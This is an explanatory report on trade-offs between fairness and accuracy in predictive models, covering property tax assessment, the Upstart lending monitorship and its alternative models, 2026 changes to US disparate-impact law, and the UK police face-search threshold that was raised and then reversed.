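Adding Census data also lowered the average assessment in poorer neighborhoods and in those where more than about 30% of residents are Black. This fits with racial inequality in property taxes documented earlier. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2021) had found that Black and Hispanic residents pay 10–13% more property tax for the same public services. Just over half of that inequality is between neighborhoods, because assessments respond less than market prices do to a home's surroundings. But the results from adding Census data are neighborhood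 averages, so the savings in a mostly Black neighborhood may have gone partly to residents who aren't Black.

All of these models were tested in simulations on past sales. The closest to a real-world trial is in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago and has used a machine learning model since 2019. The county has since cut taxes by more than $1 billion in total for owners of the cheapest 70% of homes. But it overhauled its whole assessment process after a newspaper investigation, so the model may not account for all of that cut.

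### When a conflict would return

Better accuracy doesn't guarantee a fairer tax. Suppose every home in a county sells for either $270,000 or $330,000, and the assessor misses each price by 30%, too high or too low at random. The errors are unrelated to price, so the tax is proportional on average. Valuing every home at $300,000 would cut the typical error to about 10%, but the county would overtax every $270,000 home and undertax every $330,000 one.

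*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* gives a formula that covers such cases. It puts prices and estimates in logarithms. For two models with the same average estimate, it comes to:

change in log coefficient = (rise in variance of estimates + fall in mean squared error) ÷ (2 × variance of prices)

Switching to a more accurate model makes the second term positive. The tax still becomes more regressive if the variance of the estimates falls by more than the squared error does, as it does when the careless assessor gives every home the same value. (The full formula has another term for differences in average bias. The paper prints that term with its sign reversed, but this doesn't affect the cases here.)

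Appeals can make property tax assessments more accurate but less fair. Owners of expensive homes have more money at stake, and in Cook County the owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. If their homes really were overvalued, each successful appeal makes the assessments more accurate and lowers taxes on expensive homes, but overvalued cheap homes stay overvalued.

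The same algebra makes the 907 joint gains less surprising. When a model makes the best possible use of its data, its log coefficient equals the share of the variation in log prices that it explains, minus one. A model that explains 60% of the variation has a coefficient of −0.4, and one that explains 80% has −0.2. For models like these, any new information that improves accuracy must also reduce regressivity.

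Fairness and accuracy conflict again once the county has no more useful information to add to its model. If the model explains 80% of the variation, the county could still remove the remaining regressivity by moving each estimate 25% further from the average on the log scale, but this would raise its mean squared error by a quarter. A county in this position is at the fairness-accuracy frontier, and the researchers say their findings may not apply to counties already close to it.

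Their other main reservation is about using the sale price as the label. Buyers may pay less for a home because it is in a Black neighborhood, and one study they cite found that appraisers valued homes in majority-Black neighborhoods up to 23% below comparable homes elsewhere. An assessment that matches such a price lowers the owner's tax bill but doesn't restore the home's lost value.

### Earlier evidence that fairness can be cheap

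Property tax models became fairer without anyone imposing a fairness requirement. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) did impose one in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, and found that it reduced accuracy very little. They studied four programs that could help only a limited number of people or places. Three were projects with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from a charity website.

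| Prediction | Number selected | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Who will return to jail within a year, among people with mental health needs in Johnson County, Kansas | 500 | Race and ethnicity |
| Which apartment buildings in San Jose, California, have a serious safety violation | 500 | Richer and poorer neighborhoods |
| Which students in El Salvador will drop out | 10,000 | Students much older than their classmates, and others |
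| Which classroom projects on DonorsChoose will miss their funding goal | 1,000 | Schools with more and less poverty |

The researchers measured accuracy as precision, the share of people selected who had the outcome, and fairness as equal recall across groups. Recall is the share of people with the outcome whom the program selects. Before adjustment, the jail model's recall was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the gap was larger among students in El Salvador. The researchers then used one period's data to set a separate threshold for each group and tested the thresholds on a later period. The gaps shrank substantially, and average precision changed by less than one percentage point in all four settings. Each task had only five to ten test periods, so the researchers couldn't rule out small losses in precision.

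The short lists probably help explain this result. Suppose the last 40 white people on a list of 500 each have a 50% chance of returning to jail, and the next 40 Black people in the ranking each have a 45% chance. Swapping them loses two correct selections on average, or 0.4 percentage points of precision. Rodolfa and colleagues expect a larger loss of precision where a program reaches far down the ranking, or where the data predict the outcome much better for one group than for another.

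Bad labels can also make fairness and accuracy seem to conflict when they don't. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in each of two groups are qualified, but past managers wrongly recorded 20 of the qualified people in the second group as unqualified. A model that copies the managers' records will score 100% against them, though it is right about only 90% of the applicants. A model that classifies every applicant correctly will score only 90% against the records. Anyone who trusts the records will conclude that the fairer model is ten points less accurate, when it is actually ten points more accurate.

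In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested this idea by simulation. In one experiment, they treated the rearrests recorded in ProPublica's COMPAS data as the truth, then corrupted the labels to disadvantage one group. They trained models on the corrupted labels, some with a demographic parity requirement. The fairer models were often less accurate when judged against the corrupted labels, but they were more accurate when judged against the original ones.

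For that test, the researchers had resampled the data so that both groups had the same true base rate. When they left the real difference in place, fairness reduced accuracy even against the original labels until they had added enough bias, after which it helped. According to the NeurIPS conference's published review of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), reviewers accepted the paper for its ideas but were dissatisfied with the experiments.

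In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) apply the same argument to the COMPAS dispute. They argue that rearrest data magnify racial disparities, so measuring accuracy against rearrests exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fairer. They also note that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes. This weakens any estimate of that loss, and it means nobody can directly confirm their view that the true loss is small or absent.

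### The argument that a trade-off is almost always present

In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) examine why fairness requirements can reduce accuracy. The best predictor that meets such a requirement can't be more accurate than the best predictor without it. Suppose a government predicts salaries from sex and occupation. Sex may affect salary directly, or indirectly through occupation. If society considers one of these routes discriminatory, a fair model must not let sex affect its predictions through that route. But if sex does affect salaries this way in the data, removing the effect makes the predictions less accurate.

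In the simplest linear model, closing the direct route raises mean squared error in proportion to the square of the direct effect, but narrows the gap between the sexes only in proportion to the effect itself. Removing a direct effect half as large therefore narrows the gap by half as much and adds a quarter as much error. Closing both routes is more drastic because the model must then ignore occupation altogether, including differences in occupation among women and among men.

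They tried this on 2018 Census data about government employees' salaries, and also considered differences linked to background factors such as age. Closing a route never reduced the error, and closing the indirect route increased it the most. Fairness and accuracy therefore still conflicted, but closing the direct route alone narrowed the gap between men and women substantially with only a small loss of accuracy. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) similarly reports a loss of accuracy on every data set tested, which was larger when the original model was further from the fairness target.

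Plečko and Bareinboim think that studies such as the one by Rodolfa and colleagues find no loss of accuracy partly because of the kind of fairness they choose. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, so a very good predictor may lose little accuracy by being made to satisfy it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models in those four programs were far from perfect. The jail model did more than four times as well as random selection, but only 12% of the people in the data returned to jail within a year, so many of the people it selected did not return. The short lists seem a better explanation.

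### A fairness tool in eight settings

Narla's tests of the off-the-shelf tool that adjusts each group's threshold also show that the measured loss of accuracy can vary widely. Two of the eight evaluations used the same law school data, and Narla could calculate the change in accuracy for five of the eight.

On the law school data, three models each closed about 96% of the gap in selection rates. Two of them lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy, and the third lost one point. On the health care data, the models lost between 7 and 13 points. On the COMPAS and income data, they lost 3.5 points or less, and one COMPAS model became slightly more accurate.

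As Narla acknowledges, these figures don't measure how much accuracy was lost to the fairness requirement alone. The original models used a standard threshold, but the tool chose thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the group with the outcome and the group without it, even if one is much smaller. That change can reduce ordinary accuracy even without a fairness requirement, and Narla didn't test it separately.

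Similar prediction rates across groups can also hide worse treatment. One consumer credit model originally predicted that fewer than 4% of borrowers would default, but it predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the adjustment, the rates were nearly equal, but the model predicted that about 40% of borrowers in every income group would default, when only 20% of all borrowers did.

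The COMPAS test set had only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. When Narla left out such small groups, one model's gap in error rates fell from 1.0, the largest possible, to about 0.3.

### Disagreements about facts and about the frontier

The sharpest apparent disagreement is between the property tax findings and the causal argument, and it comes mostly from their different starting points. Plečko and Bareinboim compare the best predictor with the best fair predictor, using the same information for both. Most counties could make their assessments much more accurate and fair with the data they already have, and adding Census data would allow further gains in both. A county could therefore improve on both measures now and still have to choose between them later. Narla's results are harder to fit into this explanation because the tool changed the objective as well as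 the fairness of the decisions.

Researchers disagree about how regressive property taxes are. Random variation in sale prices can make a fair tax look regressive, because a home that happens to sell for less than it is worth will look overvalued even if the assessor was right. Berry concludes that this can't explain the pattern. In *Why Are Residential Property Tax Rates Regressive?*, Amornsiripanitch (2022) attributes a large part of the pattern to this variation, 60% of the rest to flawed valuation methods, and the other 40% to infrequent reappraisal. The disagreement matters less for comparing the two models, because both are judged against the same sale prices and much of the distortion cancels out.

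The dispute over biased labels is also factual, and finding the frontier between fairness and accuracy can't settle it. Wick and colleagues could measure true accuracy only because they had created the bias themselves. A court or an employer would need outside evidence of how the records went wrong, such as victims' descriptions of offenders or a fresh review of rejected applicants.

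## Upstart's loans: how much accuracy a fairer model may cost

Lenders usually decide in private, with their lawyers, how much accuracy they will give up for a fairer model. Upstart, an online lending company, instead let an outside monitor test its model for three years. The monitor found an alternative model that would have approved more Black applicants, but the monitor and Upstart never agreed on whether it was accurate enough.

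### What the monitor tested

Upstart's model scores applicants for the banks and investors that fund the loans. It predicts how likely each applicant is to default or to repay early (which costs investors interest), and Upstart uses the predictions to decide whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. The inputs include where the applicant went to college.

In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, concluded that applicants from colleges serving many Black or Hispanic students paid more for Upstart loans than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the Center and a civil rights organization, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), agreed to make the law firm Relman Colfax a neutral monitor. The firm worked with two analytics companies and published four reports, ending with *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart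 Network's Lending Model* (2024).

Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had the same average as the rest. The monitor tested only the changed model, so nobody outside the company knows what difference the changes made.

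Lenders usually don't know applicants' race unless the loan is a mortgage, so the monitor relied on estimates based on surnames and addresses. Someone with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half a person in each group.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, then divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group. It compared Black applicants with white applicants. If a lender approves 48% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.80. Relman Colfax looked for a fairer model whenever a ratio fell below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule. It found a ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants in early 2021 and again in two later periods. No other group it tested had a ratio below 0.90, and the gaps in interest rates were too small to trigger a search. The exact ratios are confidential.

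The monitor deliberately did not adjust these comparisons for credit scores or income, because adjusting for a credit score assumes that no fairer score would work as well. Without those adjustments, the low ratio doesn't show that Upstart treated equally creditworthy people differently. The monitor often saw similar gaps in other lenders' models. Upstart told National Mortgage News that the gap was an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequality.

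The monitor also checked whether any single input predicted default mainly because it was a proxy for race, sex or age. It found no such input, but it couldn't check the combinations of inputs that the model forms internally.

### Two alternative models

The monitor built many alternative models by dropping different inputs and changing the settings that control training. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) focuses on two of them. The error figures below use Upstart's confidential measure, which combines mistakes in predicting default and early repayment.

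| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Predictions of default alone | Equally good | Missed more defaulters, but its flags were right more often |

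Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so either alternative would have raised the company's revenue at first. The banks and investors would have borne the loss, and some might have taken their money elsewhere.

The profit estimates are uncertain because they assume the existing model's predictions are correct. When the monitor checked borrowers from 2017 and early 2018, all three models had predicted too many defaults. The estimates also leave out any profit from applicants Upstart had refused who would have repaid their loans.

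### The disagreement over lost accuracy

Relman Colfax, the monitor, would probably have recommended Model 2 but not Model 4, because it set the limit on added error at 10 points. Upstart divides past loans into batches and tests a model on each batch after training it on the others. The error varies between batches, and with five batches the average had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor reasoned that by using its model, Upstart had accepted that the model's error might be 10 points higher or lower than the average. An alternative whose average error fell within that range could therefore serve the business as well.

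Upstart argued that the monitor should instead compare the models batch by batch. Suppose the current model's error on five batches is 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020, and an alternative's is 5 points higher on each. The current model's average has a standard error of about 7 points, so the monitor would accept the alternative. A batch-by-batch comparison would show that the alternative is worse every time.

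Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out which model is more accurate, because a difficult batch raises both models' errors and cancels out. The monitor didn't deny that a small difference could be real. It doubted that the difference would matter once conditions changed. To check, it trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same years, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from early 2019 it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better in two of five batches. (The monitor had used data up to 2021 to decide which inputs to drop, so this wasn't a clean test on the future.)

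Oddly, the monitor's limit gives a lender less room to choose a fairer model if it measures its own model more carefully, even if neither model changes. With 15 batches instead of 5, the standard error would have been nearer 5 points, and Model 2 would barely have passed.

Upstart's usual practice also supports its side. It generally replaces its model only when a new one is at least 1 point better, so it considers a 1-point gain worth some trouble and expense. Model 2 would have given up almost 5 points. Upstart also argued that it differs from an ordinary bank because it sells accurate predictions and its investors are very sensitive to their accuracy.

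The monitor's best argument was that a lender that insists on equal accuracy, as Upstart did, will rarely adopt a fairer model, however thorough its search. Developers tune a model to do well on one chosen measure, so nearly any alternative will look a little worse on that measure. Relman Colfax pointed out that other lenders accept larger losses in accuracy, in some cases up to 5% on a standard measure.

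Upstart had replaced its model before the monitor finished the analysis, so it never had to accept or reject Model 2. It adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger, but rejected the rule about lost accuracy. Upstart said the monitor's approach would reduce its models' accuracy too much and that its own new search method could reduce the gaps substantially. The monitor didn't verify this, and Upstart planned to use the new method mainly when a ratio fell below 0.80.

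### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Fairer alternatives like Model 2 exist because many models can predict an outcome almost equally well, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose savings and years in a job are about equally good at predicting default, and people with more of one usually have more of the other. A model can rely mostly on either with about the same accuracy. But if Black applicants have less in savings than white applicants with as many years in their jobs, the model that relies on savings will refuse more Black applicants than the model that relies on years in a job.

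Ordinary training picks the model with the smallest error, even if the difference is tiny, without considering the gap between groups. The first accurate model a lender trains is therefore rarely the fairest of the similarly accurate models it could have trained. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies should therefore have a legal duty to search for fairer ones.

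Imagine a lender that trains five models on the same records. Each approves 60% of white applicants.

| Model | Accuracy | Black applicants approved | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 82.0% | 45% | 0.75 |
| W | 81.9% | 42% | 0.70 |
| X | 81.8% | 51% | 0.85 |
| Y | 81.3% | 54% | 0.90 |
| Z | 79.5% | 57% | 0.95 |

If the lender will accept no loss of accuracy, it has to use V. If it will give up a quarter of a percentage point, it can use X, which approves six more of every 100 Black applicants and makes 20 more mistakes per 10,000 applications. It can use Y if it will give up one point, and Z if it will give up two and a half. The lender has no reason to use W, which is less accurate and less fair than V.

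If the lender measured accuracy on 10,000 applicants, each figure would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. A limit like the monitor's would then allow X but not Y. The lender should still check which mistakes X adds, because a default costs the lender more than refusing a good borrower.

### Searching for a fairer model

A trial-and-error search, like the monitor's, can find a fairer model but can't prove that none exists. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that can do both for linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a cutoff.

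1. The lender or auditor chooses the gap to reduce, such as the difference in false negative rates between groups.
2. They turn the business need into firm limits. For example, the alternative's overall false positive and false negative rates may be no higher than the current model's.
3. An optimization program looks for the linear model with the smallest gap that stays within those limits. It counts actual mistakes, whereas ordinary training uses an approximation that is easier to compute.
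4. As it runs, the program keeps track of the smallest gap it has found and of a floor, the value below which it has proved that no permitted model can go. If the smallest gap is below the current model's, the lender has a fairer alternative. If the floor rises to the current model's gap, no such alternative exists.
5. The lender tests any alternative on records that played no part in the search.

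Gillis and colleagues applied their method to consumer finance data and found that ordinary training can produce models with avoidable gaps between groups. A proof that no fairer alternative exists covers only linear models with the same inputs, on the records searched, so a fairer model of another type might still exist.

The last step matters because, with a fixed set of records and known outcomes, it is almost always possible to find a model that looks fairer and no less accurate (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024, *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*). For instance, someone could write a rule that approves exactly those Black applicants in the file who repaid, but it would be useless for judging new applicants.

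A lender searching in good faith can have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose it compares 100 models, all with a true approval ratio of 0.80, using 1,000 applicants from each group. Each measured ratio has a standard error of about 0.03. If the errors are independent, the highest measured ratio will typically be about 0.88, but that model's ratio will fall back to about 0.80 on new applicants. In practice the lender would test all the models on the same people, so the errors would be partly shared and the overestimate would be smaller.

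Laufer and colleagues also point out that the groups' sizes and base rates limit which combinations of accuracy and approval gap are possible, so even a perfectly accurate model can fail demographic parity. Finding the fairest model at a given level of accuracy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every such problem quickly. But they found that simple searches work well in practice and take little compute, so the difficulty is a poor reason not to look for a fairer model.

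They also don't show whether borrowers are better off. A lender could, for example, adopt a model that serves its business equally well but narrows the gap between groups by making everyone worse off, including the group the model was meant to help.

### When more approvals hurt borrowers

Approving more people for loans can also harm some of them, because defaulting lowers their credit scores. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues studied how loan decisions affect borrowers' credit scores. In a later simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting. With those values, a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if they have more than a two-thirds chance of repaying.

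Now suppose the lender gains one unit from each repaid loan and loses four on each default. It breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying and refuses anyone below that. To equalize approval rates, it has to approve 200 more people from the group with lower scores. What happens to them depends on how likely they are to repay:

- If each has a 75% chance, 150 repay and 50 default. Their scores rise by about 19 points on average, and the lender loses 50 units.
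- If each has a 50% chance, 100 repay and 100 default. Their scores fall by about 38 points on average, and the lender loses 300 units.

In the second case, demographic parity has left the group with worse credit than it would have had under a lender that sought only profit. Liu and colleagues proved that requiring equal approval rates can raise a group's average credit score, leave it unchanged or lower it, and that the same is true of equalizing approval rates only among people who would repay. These requirements are more likely to help if the lender has been underestimating the group's ability to repay, because the extra borrowers are then more likely to repay than the lender estimates.

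Relman Colfax, the Upstart monitor, considered this danger. It tested predictions of default separately from predictions of early repayment, because only default bears on whether borrowers can afford their loans. Model 2's extra error did not come from its default predictions. Model 4 missed more defaulters, which gave the firm a further reason not to recommend it.

### What US law requires in late 2026

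Upstart and the monitor both assumed that a credit model could be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. Regulators had long read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) this way, under a doctrine called disparate impact. If a model put a protected group at a disadvantage, the lender had to show that the model met a legitimate business need. The model could still be illegal if a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need. In 2020 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) required Upstart to research such alternatives as part of an agreement about its model.

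The federal government has since abandoned this approach. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. An executive order can't amend ECOA, but the CFPB could change Regulation B, which implements the act, and did so on April 22, 2026. According to the bureau's summary of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new version removes the "effects test" and states that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The law firm Husch Blackwell (2026) notes that the bureau adopted the rule as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule took effect on July 21.

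Intentional discrimination is still illegal, and lenders can't use race as an input. The bureau also stopped lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, which offer loans to people who would otherwise struggle to get them. During its dispute with the monitor, Upstart had proposed such a program, which would have used applicants' neighborhoods to offer lower rates to disadvantaged groups.

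At least two lawsuits challenge the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. The Alliance lists BLDS, one of the analytics companies that worked on the Upstart monitorship, as a fellow plaintiff. Two other organizations sued in Massachusetts on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

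It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of ECOA, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law, so borrowers can still sue and argue that ECOA covers disparate impact. But the act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

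Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, according to Kate Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). Mortgages also come under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that this act allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB's rule doesn't change that, but the act doesn't cover most personal loans.

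Some states still enforce the doctrine. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state had accused Earnest, among other things, of disadvantaging Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending and other areas (Smith, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, 2026). In November, several states opposed a federal investigation of Wells Fargo's programs for homebuyers of color (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices*, 2026).

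New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers home lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026, arguing that the surest way for a lender to comply is to consider race, which federal law forbids in credit decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A search like the Upstart monitor's partly avoids this problem, because the lender uses race only to compare models and then applies one model to everyone without considering race.

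The association also says the rule requires lenders to prove that no less discriminatory option existed. A trial-and-error search can't prove that, and Gillis and colleagues' method can do so only for linear models.

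## UK police face search: a fairer threshold adopted and withdrawn

Upstart replaced its model before it had to decide whether to adopt the fairer alternative its monitor had found. UK police chiefs did adopt a fairer threshold for their national face search in 2024. The threshold sets how similar two faces must be before the software reports a possible match. The change lasted only until the next month because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

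### How a face search works

The Police National Database combines records from forces across the UK. It includes about 19 million custody images, which are photographs that police took of people they had detained. When officers have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, a doorbell or social media, they can compare it with all of these images. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software puts the number of searches at about 25,000 a month. A search has four steps:

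1. The software, from a company called Cognitec, extracts the features of the suspect's face.
2. It compares them with the features in each custody image and gives each image a similarity score.
3. It returns the highest-scoring images above the threshold, up to a set number. If no image scores high enough, it returns nothing.
4. A trained operator compares the returned faces with the picture by eye and passes any likely match to an investigating officer, who should look for other evidence before acting.

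If the suspect is in the database, the software may fail to return them, and the hit rate is the share of these searches that return the right person. If the suspect isn't in the database, anyone the software returns is the wrong person, and the false positive rate is the share of these searches that return anyone. A false positive may make a suspect of a stranger with a similar face, usually someone of the same sex and ethnic group as the person in the picture.

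A single threshold can produce very different false positive rates for two groups if images of different people tend to get higher similarity scores in one group than in the other. The table shows a hypothetical 100 searches per group for people who are not in the database, counted by the highest score that any image receives.

| Highest score for a stranger | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 90 | 50 |
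| 0.70 to 0.80 | 9 | 40 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 1 | 10 |
| Above 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.80 for both groups gives a false positive rate of 1% for Group A and 10% for Group B. At a threshold of 0.90, both rates are zero. But the right person's image sometimes scores below 0.90, especially if the picture is poor, so the higher threshold also misses more suspects.

### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a Home Office-commissioned test of the Cognitec software. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Some photographs imitated custody images, and the others were smartphone pictures, ordinary camera pictures and selfies. The test database held about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white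 men and women.

The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's custody-style photograph in the database and 3,914 without it. With no threshold, the right person ranked first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The next table shows the results at five thresholds.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False positive rate, everyone | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
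|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was almost 100 times as high for Black women as for white women. That ratio is very imprecise, because the 0.1% rate for white women represents about one of roughly 800 searches. As the threshold drops to 0.75 and then 0.70, the ratio falls to 12 and then 5, but the difference between the two rates grows from 10 percentage points to 35 and then 57. The lowest threshold produces by far the most false matches for Black women, yet it would seem the fairest to someone who looked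 only at the ratio.

Age mattered as well. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for people over 41.

The strictest threshold, 0.90, equalized false positive rates by eliminating false positives, but it made false negative rates less equal. Hit rates were 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. A missed match rarely harms the suspect, who stays unidentified, but it may matter a good deal to the victim.

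On these photographs, a threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise. Compared with 0.80, it lowers the hit rate by 1.6 points and the false positive rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%. Police could lose fewer matches by using 0.85 only for pictures of Black women. But they would then have to sort suspects by apparent race and sex and hold them to different standards, as with the group thresholds considered for Broward County.

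The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates UK forces, have refused to say what threshold police use, but the Home Office says the hit rate at the police setting was over 99%. Based on the laboratory's figures, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

### Why police searches would give different rates

The national database is about 100 times the size of the test database, so it is much more likely to contain a stranger who resembles the suspect. It also has a different mix of people. In recent arrest figures cited by the National Physical Laboratory, Black women were about 1% of those arrested and white women about 13%. If the national database has the same mix as the arrest figures, it holds about 6 times as many images of Black women as the test database and about 84 times as many of white women.

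If false matches came only from the suspect's own group and each image added an independent chance of a false match, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.80 would be around 50% for Black women and 8% for white women. These figures are rough and probably too high, because some faces produce many false matches and others hardly any. But they suggest that false positives are far more common in police searches than in the test, and that the gap between Black and white women, though still large, is far less than a hundredfold.

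Who ends up on the list also depends on whose pictures police search for. The laboratory looked at the top-scoring stranger in each search at a threshold of 0.70. When it searched for all six groups equally often, 37% of these strangers were Black women and 4% were white men. When it reweighted the searches to match arrest numbers, 9% were Black women and 29% were white men. Black women were still heavily overrepresented, partly because the laboratory kept its balanced database.

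### The threshold goes up and comes back down

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based partly on NPCC documents, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex, according to the documents. The higher threshold also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit, and the order was reversed the following month.

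The Home Office published the laboratory's findings in December 2025, more than a year later. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, had heard about the bias only the week before, which its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls "disappointing". The elected commissioners who oversee police forces said the technology had gone into use "without adequate safeguards in place", according to DIGIT, a technology news site.

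### What the fall from 56% to 14% can show

These percentages count searches that returned at least one face, whether or not it was the right one. They don't reveal how many correct matches police lost. Here are two invented sets of 100 searches that both fit the published figures:

| | Mostly clear pictures | Mostly poor pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects who are in the database | 15 | 50 |
| Lower threshold: right person returned | 15 | 45 |
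| Lower threshold: only wrong people returned | 41 | 11 |
| Higher threshold: right person returned | 14 | 14 |
| Higher threshold: only wrong people returned | 0 | 0 |
| Correct matches lost | 1 | 31 |

In the left-hand column, the higher threshold removes 41 misleading results and loses one correct match, so the forces' complaint is weak there. In the right-hand column it loses more than two-thirds of the correct matches, which makes the complaint serious.

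The laboratory's results support the left-hand column. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false positive and lowered the hit rate by only seven percentage points. But the laboratory used mostly clear photographs, and the right person may score much lower when the image is a blurred still from a security camera.

Scottish figures also suggest that police had few correct matches to lose. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counts 3,813 searches of the national database by Police Scotland in 2023–24. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* puts the success rate at 2%. If that rate was typical of the UK, nearly all of the 56% were wrong or did not help the investigation, and the higher threshold lost at most about two correct matches per 100 searches. Those two could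 still have been most of the correct matches police got. Scotland may not be typical, since many of its custody images were too poor to use.

The forces' complaint is some evidence that they lost something useful. However, an officer notices immediately when a search returns nothing, and may never find out that an earlier lead was wrong. Police could measure the loss in true identifications by rerunning a sample of old searches at both thresholds and counting how often each returned a suspect whose identity investigators had confirmed by other means. The published figures include no such count, so the loss is unknown.

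UK police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to inspection figures quoted in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. Before the change, the share was 56%. A lower threshold could explain the rise, but so could better pictures, a larger database or a different way of counting.

### Whether officers catch the mistakes

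Police defend the lower threshold by saying that people check every result. The Home Office says a match is intelligence and not evidence, that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both look at the faces, and that they must always seek corroboration. After the laboratory's test, police reissued their training and guidance. According to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from face searches of the national database.

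If these checks work well, a low threshold mostly just takes up officers' time, and it may find suspects whom a higher one would miss. But the faces aren't easy to check. The software searches 19 million images for those most similar to the suspect's picture, so operators are often comparing lookalikes. The laboratory tested the software but not the operators, so its results don't show whether checking removes the gap between groups. It is also unknown how many people police have questioned because of a wrong match.

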